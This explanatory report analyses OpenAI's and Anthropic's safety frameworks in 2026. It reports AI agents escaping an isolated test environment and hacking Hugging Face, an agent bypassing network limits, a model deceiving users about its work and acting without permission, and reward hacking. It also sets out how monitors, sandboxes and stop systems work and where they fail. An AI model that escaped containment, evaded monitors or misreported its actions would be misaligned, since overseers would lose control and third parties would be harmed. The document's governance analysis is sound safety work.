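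OpenAI must run these tests before deployment. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it also picks a checkpoint to test during development. The 2023 version of the framework promised tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI now has more freedom to test when it matters, but a model could also become Critical during training when no test is scheduled.

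### Safeguards against a misaligned model

The framework has separate standards for protecting against malicious users and against a misaligned model. For a misaligned model, OpenAI must rule out each plausible known route to severe harm by showing that at least one of five claims holds.

The simplest claim is that the model cannot carry out the harm on its own, which tests of long-range autonomy might show. This claim stops holding as models improve. Two other claims, about the model's tendencies, are that it applies human values in unfamiliar situations and that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. OpenAI would accept evidence from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, from large-scale use in realistic settings, and from the record of earlier deployments. It gives an attempt to escape a container (an isolated computing environment) as an example of evidence against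 the claim about instructions. OpenAI's own agents made such an attempt in July 2026.

Another possible claim is that people and monitoring systems will catch harmful actions in time. To test this, OpenAI suggests that its testers train an agent to be as hostile as they like, or play the agent themselves, and then check that the monitors detect a high share of its harmful actions. If a monitor alerts a person, the company should also have studies showing that people with the same level of expertise understand the alerts and act before significant harm occurs.

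The last claim is that the model has no access to anything through which it could do harm. For this claim, OpenAI proposes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past a deliberately weaker version of the company's security. If the model fails, there is some reason to think that the real controls have a margin of safety. The test can give warning before a real escape, but it only covers weaknesses that its designers thought of. The agents in the July incident got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages.

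OpenAI sets no figures for its safeguards. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the list of safeguards is illustrative. The company explains that safeguards should fit the particular risk and that many of the techniques still need research. OpenAI could have left the techniques open, since a fixed list written in April 2025 would have aged badly, and still set targets, such as the share of hostile actions that a monitor must catch. It set a target of this kind in August 2026, when it aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. Without such targets, an outsider can hardly tell whether a release broke the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* made the same complaint about the industry as a whole.

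### Who recommends and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find that the safeguards fall short. The chief executive or a designee then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms. Leadership can also act without consulting the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

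The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board is the only body in this process that can overrule the chief executive, but a release does not need its prior approval.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind this process, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

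### The clause about rivals

OpenAI may lower its requirements in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presents this as a response to a changed risk landscape. It reasons that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk for everyone and so limits how much OpenAI's own caution can achieve.

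One objection is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Another is that being safer than a careless rival is a low standard. OpenAI included that condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but if several companies each stayed only slightly safer than the least safe one, they could still all become less safe over time.

The reasoning also applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a refusal by OpenAI's model prevents less harm. But a rival's misaligned model doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer, and losing control of both would be worse than losing control of one. The clause makes no exception for safeguards against misalignment. A strict reading of the condition about overall risk should rule out lowering those safeguards, but OpenAI would interpret the condition itself.

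### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to the company's announcement, the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The new framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, and its definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

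It also names loss of control as a risk category, which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework did not. The definition includes the usual failures of human control, as well as autonomous conduct by a model that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. There are three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can accomplish | How well it can deceive or evade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow tests that push it to do so |
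| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained work | Reliably evades many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can no longer reliably detect an evasion of human control or rule one out |

These tiers address the problem more directly than the Tracked Categories do, because they combine skill with concealment. But OpenAI does not explain how to classify a model with expert skills and little ability to deceive. It also calls the tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement, and attaches no particular safeguards to them, relying instead on a general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A model at tier 2 would badly weaken one of OpenAI's main safeguards, monitoring the model's written reasoning, and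 the document does not specify a replacement.

The framework's coverage of internal use is also limited. The assessments apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI does not list those cases, so a research model it never plans to release could fall outside the framework.

### The models in the July 2026 incident

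Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal research prototype, took part in the break-in. OpenAI gave no Preparedness level for either in its first account of the incident, on 21 July 2026.

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certainly High in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, and *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had classified its earlier systems as High rather than Critical. The prototype's level is unknown. It cannot have been officially Critical, because OpenAI first gave a model that designation in September. It may have had no level at all, since the compulsory tests come before deployment and only a few staff used the prototype.

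If both models were High, OpenAI had to apply its security controls, which include dividing up networks, isolating workloads, restricting access, and having on-call staff monitor security logs around the clock. OpenAI wrote these controls mainly to protect models from people, although several also help contain a model. The agents broke out of the test environment even though it was isolated, with network access only for installing software packages.

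The safeguards against misuse did not apply because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Those against misalignment applied only to "large-scale internal deployment". The test was large, with tens of thousands of agents, but a test is not normally a deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) puts testing under research and reserves "internal deployment" for practical work by employees. On the most natural reading, the framework therefore did not require anyone to monitor the agents for misalignment during the test. The framework did call for a version of the model with almost no refusals, but it set no special containment standard for testing it.

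The Frontier Governance Framework adds little. It lists isolated execution with restricted outgoing traffic "by default" among OpenAI's security measures, but the framework may not have covered the prototype.

If the prototype had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would have needed safeguards against both malicious people and the model itself throughout development, and would have had to halt development until it had specified them. The break-in looks similar to one of the two conditions for Critical. The agents themselves chose to target Hugging Face, and they combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on its servers. It is debatable whether those servers were "hardened", and OpenAI has not said that the prototype met the condition.

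This makes the framework circular, because OpenAI needed the test to find out the model's level but needed to know the level to decide how secure the test should be. It did underestimate the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave this as the reason monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI had already warned in version 2 of the framework that a capable hacking model with long-range autonomy might bypass isolation or monitoring and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk, but it had not turned the warning into a rule for tests.

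### Cybersecurity from High to Critical

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months. The first model OpenAI treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model then in development that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

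Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

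This is strong evidence of exceptional ability, but the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only a few. OpenAI seems to have resolved this doubt cautiously.

The designation was the first real test of the central rule. The rule, in the table since April 2025, required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had slowed development considerably but had not halted it completely. It had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, four days before it announced the designation.

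Whether OpenAI satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. In the September post, it stated that safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, that alignment must meet "a very high standard", and that the company must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It applied the alignment and containment requirements to internal development as well as release. These are sensible goals, but OpenAI published no criteria for judging whether they are met.

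OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also relies on filters and account monitoring. In a simulation based on the July incident, run without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. This result is encouraging but, like those from OpenAI's other tests modelled on the incident, it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of failure.

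According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

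### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond the current version, and that the revision would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI described a system in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and again before release.

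As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework. Version 2 therefore remains the formal policy, while the newer requirements for training and testing are in various posts on the company's website. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group must review any change to the framework and make a recommendation on it. Version 2 does not require this process when OpenAI changes a practice it has described only in a post. The November post is also less definite about oversight. It says the group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient.

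OpenAI has also proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI considers its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The first level would prioritize whether people can still monitor the model. This general measure might identify a dangerous model that was unremarkable in all three Tracked Categories, but a perplexity score alone would not show what the model could do or which safeguards it needed.

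## What OpenAI requires of training runs and tests since August 2026

The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require OpenAI to monitor the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has since added rules that apply to training runs and tests regardless of what the company later decides about release. It announced them in posts between August and November. Some were requirements from the start, while others are guidelines that OpenAI is still putting into practice.

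### Isolation and monitoring from August

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused inference (running a model to produce output) for frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its computing jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the July agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

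A second reason for caution came on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to new environments first.

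OpenAI described the new requirements in its post of that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It requires a stronger sandbox (an isolated computing environment) for any workload that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model, and for any software that a model's output could compromise while the software is processing it. The second requirement matters because the July agents got out through a supporting service, a server that supplied software packages.

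OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that a break-in at one workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent permissions, and began testing the boundaries with simulated attacks. The strictest controls apply to Astra, models built for cybersecurity, and all other cyber-related work. OpenAI wrote that it had "started implementing" these requirements, so in August it had not yet met them everywhere.

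OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model of "Sol capability or higher". This means models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the July break-in. For Astra, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, even outside training and evaluation. Previously, OpenAI concentrated on internal deployment and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and left out some other training and inference that used tools.

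This threshold depends on a model's general ability and its access to tools, not on OpenAI's plans for release. The research prototype mainly responsible for the July break-in was comparable in scale to Sol, so the rule would probably cover it. OpenAI also no longer has to know how well a model can hack before it monitors the test that measures hacking ability, which removes part of the circularity in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI does not explain how it decides whether a new model has reached Sol's level. Weaker models can also do harm. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave a police department an invented witness account.

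Monitoring begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, the reasoning available to them and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding such activity.

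If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, before this rule, a run continued after a monitoring tool raised an alert.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* attributes the overhead to the wider coverage. The overhead is a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing, which includes work outside the rule. It is still large enough to give the company a reason to narrow the coverage later, and OpenAI has committed to that coverage only in a post.

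OpenAI also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. It is improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, so that they detect and discourage unsafe conduct in more kinds of task. It is training models to be more honest about their actions and limits. The company said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but did not specify in August what evidence would be enough.

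### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the pause began on the day of the incident, work resumed on 1 October.

The August network design was supposed to prevent a single failure from giving a model internet access. Either the design had a gap or OpenAI had not yet applied it to this run. The second explanation would fit the company's statement that the work was unfinished, but it would also mean OpenAI had resumed frontier training before its new controls were fully in place.

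The pauses of 2026 differed in what they stopped:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Frontier-model inference in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until OpenAI cleared each workload |
| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| From 7 August | Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Until each workload met the standard |
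| Until 28 August | The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | OpenAI held it back while it studied smaller runs |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI has since cited the September pause in arguing for common industry standards. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. A company in that position will find it easier to pause for 11 days than for six months, so a few short pauses are limited evidence of what it would do if a problem took much longer to fix.

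In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training it had paused. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead without asking the user for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

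OpenAI therefore withheld a model because of tendencies that no Preparedness threshold covers. Sam Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and develop later GPT-6 models from it. During that work, only rules on training and internal use can limit the risk.

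### The guidelines for reinforcement learning runs

On 28 September, the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper offers guidelines on technical safeguards, how a company approves and supervises a run, and how incidents are investigated.

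The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They do not apply when employees start using a model for their own work, or when OpenAI releases it. They also do not cover separate evaluations of hacking ability, such as the one in July, because these are not training runs. The main protection in such evaluations is still the August rules on isolation and monitoring.

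The first technical task is to avoid teaching a model to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including reward hacks, in which the model gets the score without doing what the task was meant to teach. OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people check the training tasks, and that developers adjust the graders, the programs that score each attempt, to penalise reward hacks. Both recommendations are sensible after the summer, when models were given impossible tasks and rewarded for cheating.

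OpenAI also wants to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader that could read the reasoning might reward a model for thoughts that merely look acceptable. The model could then learn to cheat without writing down its plan, which would make the cheating much harder for people to notice. Monitors can still read the reasoning because they raise alerts and do not set scores. Even with this separation, OpenAI might gradually select for models that reveal less if it kept abandoning runs in which the reasoning triggered alerts and continuing the others.

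Under another guideline, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds beyond which this blocks further progress. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, the results reveal little about how it will behave elsewhere.

To test containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis, to attack its own sandboxes and networks. The attacks should cover every service the model could touch during training, including stored copies of internet material. OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, for example in storage where entries can't be changed once written. This would have helped in July, when staff accidentally erased some of the agents' messages while repairing a service. It would help less against false entries, because the storage would preserve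 those too.

The live monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches a large share of the misaligned actions that occur. A monitor with high recall usually raises more false alarms. Suppose 20,000 agents each complete one task a day, and the monitor wrongly raises an urgent alert in one task out of 1,000. Staff would have to handle 20 false alarms a day, each with a 30-minute deadline. They might become less careful, or managers might make the monitor less sensitive to keep research moving. A useful standard would therefore need to state both the share of misaligned actions the monitor must catch and the number of false alarms staff can properly investigate.

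If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This covers a case the August rule left open, where a page goes out at night and no one answers. But the person who acknowledges an alert could still make the wrong decision.

Several senior managers should review the safety documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家 lists the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This gives safety staff more power than the Preparedness Framework does, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. OpenAI also wants to hold senior research managers accountable for the documentation and the response to any incident, partly through their performance reviews.

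All of these people work for the company that wants to finish the run. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold it alone. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, has a more basic objection. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him arguing that people need to look beyond specific rules and talk about culture. A veto is of little use if the people who hold it expect to suffer for using it. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by calling for dissenting views and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why.

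Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed, such as training data it generated or scores it gave to other models' work, and remove its influence if necessary. Of all the guidelines, this one most directly addresses the risk that a model passes its faults on to a successor. It would probably be hard to carry out, because a later model may already have learned from the data, and the developer might then have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat weeks of training.

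After an incident, OpenAI wants developers to find the root cause and escalate their response according to severity. Mowshowitz objects that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. His case is strong because, if a company counted only successful breaches, better containment would reduce the number of incidents without making the model any less inclined to cause them.

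### What a safety case has to argue

OpenAI ideally wants this documentation to amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI extends the term to a particular training context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies it to development, which includes training and fine-tuning, and proposes that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

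A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that another two weeks of training will not cause serious harm outside the company. The developer would have to identify the ways such harm could occur and show that each is unlikely enough. A good test score can support one of the smaller claims but is not a safety case by itself.

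*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make about a system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

The first argument gets weaker as training makes a model more capable. The third is difficult to make during training, because the developer is still trying to give the model the tendencies the argument relies on. The fourth requires advisers that people already have good reason to trust. For a frontier training run in 2026, developers will therefore usually have to rely mainly on control measures.

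An argument from control can look stronger than it is if safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose a sandbox fails to contain one dangerous action in 100, and a monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards will fail on only one action in 10,000. But the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox may also help it avoid the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every action that escapes the sandbox, and the combined failure rate is still one in 100. A safety case therefore has to include evidence about how safeguards fail together, which testing each one separately cannot provide.

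OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". An aircraft maker can test a design and then build many aircraft from it, but a training run changes the model continually, so evidence about one checkpoint may not apply to the next. This is a real difficulty, but it leaves open what a developer should do when it cannot make an adequate case, whereas a company in a traditional safety-critical industry would usually wait until it could.

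Feakins and colleagues at the University of York want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, drawing on a method with a long history in safety-critical industries. Current practice looks weak by their definition, because a company can keep a long list of safeguards without connecting them in an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's guidelines are open to this criticism, since they are mostly a list of things a careful developer would do. Mowshowitz calls them a good aspirational list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

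To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to state in advance how much risk it considers acceptable for a run. It would also need to specify which checkpoints, tools and networks the case covers, explain how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, and ask people with no stake in the run to look for mistakes. If the model then gained a new tool or became much more capable than forecast, the old case would no longer justify continuing the run.

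A developer that did all this would still face problems that engineers in other industries have largely avoided. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), a post by another York researcher, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They miss some of the risks if the boundary is too narrow, and have to account for risks they cannot control if it is too wide. In the July incident, for example, a safety case that covered only the model and its sandbox would have missed the package server and the services through which agents exchanged messages.

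Engineers also usually argue that a system is safe under specified conditions and when people use it as intended. Long doubts that these methods transfer easily to advanced AI, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work. A misaligned model may itself search for conditions that its designers did not consider. The practical response is to keep the conditions of a training run as narrow as possible, which is easier than restricting what millions of customers do with a released model.

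Outsiders also have to trust the evidence. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, objects that nobody outside a laboratory can confirm that the tested system is the one in use or that a transcript is complete. Storage that prevents later changes does not solve this, because the company still chooses what to show. Tang points to software whose components carry hash values, short codes that change if anyone alters the component. A similar method could show that an assessor had examined the right checkpoint, but not that the tests were any good. The outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November are to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will test claims about, for example, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

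### How quickly OpenAI can stop a run

In a reply to two members of the United States Congress, OpenAI wrote that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* newsroom. Once someone gives the order, the system stops further output from the models in a research workload within 35 seconds. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built this control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not need to build their own.

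With this system, the longest response that meets OpenAI's targets takes about an hour:

| Step | Time allowed | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes | When the monitoring system surfaces the activity |
| Decision | 30 minutes | When the teams receive the urgent alert |
| Stop | 35 seconds | When someone gives the order |
| Total | 60 minutes and 35 seconds | When the monitoring system surfaces the activity |

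In August, OpenAI gave no figure for the last step, stopping. That step now takes about 1% of the total time, so OpenAI could save much more time by issuing alerts or making decisions faster. The half-hours for alerts and decisions are both upper limits, and responding to an obvious breach might take far less time. But the first is a target that OpenAI may sometimes miss, and the second applies only if the system has identified a likely breach of a critical boundary.

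Anthropic's four disclosed sessions, in which models reached real systems during tests, lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If a monitor had surfaced the problem at the very start, a response within an hour would have ended the shortest session a tenth of the way through and the longest about 3% of the way through. But OpenAI's hour starts when a monitor surfaces the problem, which may be long after the model first does something wrong. If the monitor surfaced nothing until nine hours into a ten-hour session, a response could comply fully with OpenAI's rules without ending the session early.

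Detection was also the slowest part of the response in July, taking about eight days at OpenAI and three at AISI. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, but its tests do not show how quickly that monitoring would detect an unfamiliar problem.

An hour can also be too long, since 15 real systems downloaded and ran harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 within about that time during Anthropic's tests. OpenAI has therefore removed the human decision in one important case during training. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the automatic order uses the same stop system, training should stop well under a minute after detection.

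The 35-second figure refers only to the model's output. A program the model has already started on someone else's computer may keep running, and stopping the model does not recover stolen data. In July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, so stopping the agents would not necessarily have stopped that code. Someone would still have had to warn Hugging Face and clean up its systems.

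### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI brought the new measures together on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one. It relies on different safeguards as the model gains access to more of the outside world.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
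| Research | Sandboxed environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, if staff give it access | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Tools and data that outside users connect | Alignment and system-level controls |

The clearest change in the first stage is that frontier models train without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and a further barrier cuts off the entire cluster. OpenAI has concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It bases the internet restriction on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it could restore access if it judged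 that these had improved enough.

OpenAI checks the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their environment, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This should find more weaknesses than occasional inspections by people. But the model in training may soon be more capable than the models that tested its sandbox, and a testing model that deliberately performed badly would make the sandbox look safer than it is.

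OpenAI also measures how monitorable a model is, both during training and before deployment. A model that mentions in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI can use a decline in monitorability as a warning that one of its main safeguards is weakening, before a serious incident reveals it.

OpenAI now monitors every internal use of a frontier model with tools. It is particularly concerned about models that bypass security restrictions, leak data, or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. This monitoring covers more than the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May, which applies to only some of the models OpenAI uses internally.

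The ban on live internet access makes training safer, but it means OpenAI has to decide whether a model is aligned enough for internal deployment using evidence from an environment that lacks some of the things the model will soon be able to reach. Claude models in Anthropic's tests broke into real systems partly because they took them for simulated ones, and a model trained entirely on simulated systems might make the same mistake. The review before internal deployment therefore needs some evidence that the model will behave well when its actions affect real people, in addition to confirming that it behaved well in training. OpenAI could gather this evidence by giving the model limited access at first and extending it slowly.

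## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Risk Reports and training delays

OpenAI kept its capability thresholds and announced its new rules for training and testing in separate posts. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, five months before it discovered that its models had broken into real systems during tests. It dropped its promise to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate and promised instead to publish its reasoning about the risks. It has still paused or delayed several kinds of training and testing in 2026, although the new policy did not require it to.

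### From safety levels to version 3

Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk below an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with this promise. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to meet the standard of a higher level, and pause if it could not.

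The policy addressed loss of control through two abilities, autonomous replication and AI research. The first version had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because it had decided that replication at the level first described did not call for stronger protection. At the same time it added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. If a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had dealt with them.

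On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it admitted that such conclusions were becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy took effect and required such reports regularly. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was the latest as of mid-November.

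Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what several developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

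The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its thresholds covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, and if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, because these models could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

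Anthropic recommends that all developers at this threshold make "a strong argument" that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Its own promise is only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk. It expects to meet the industry-wide standard too, but does not guarantee that it will.

The rewrite also introduced Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. These goals are not hard commitments either. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. By April it had met two of the goals, including one to launch several ambitious security research projects.

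Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances, most of which depend on its competitors. Its two commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A third commitment, to try to match a competitor's better safeguards, applies whether or not a model crosses that threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
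|---|---|
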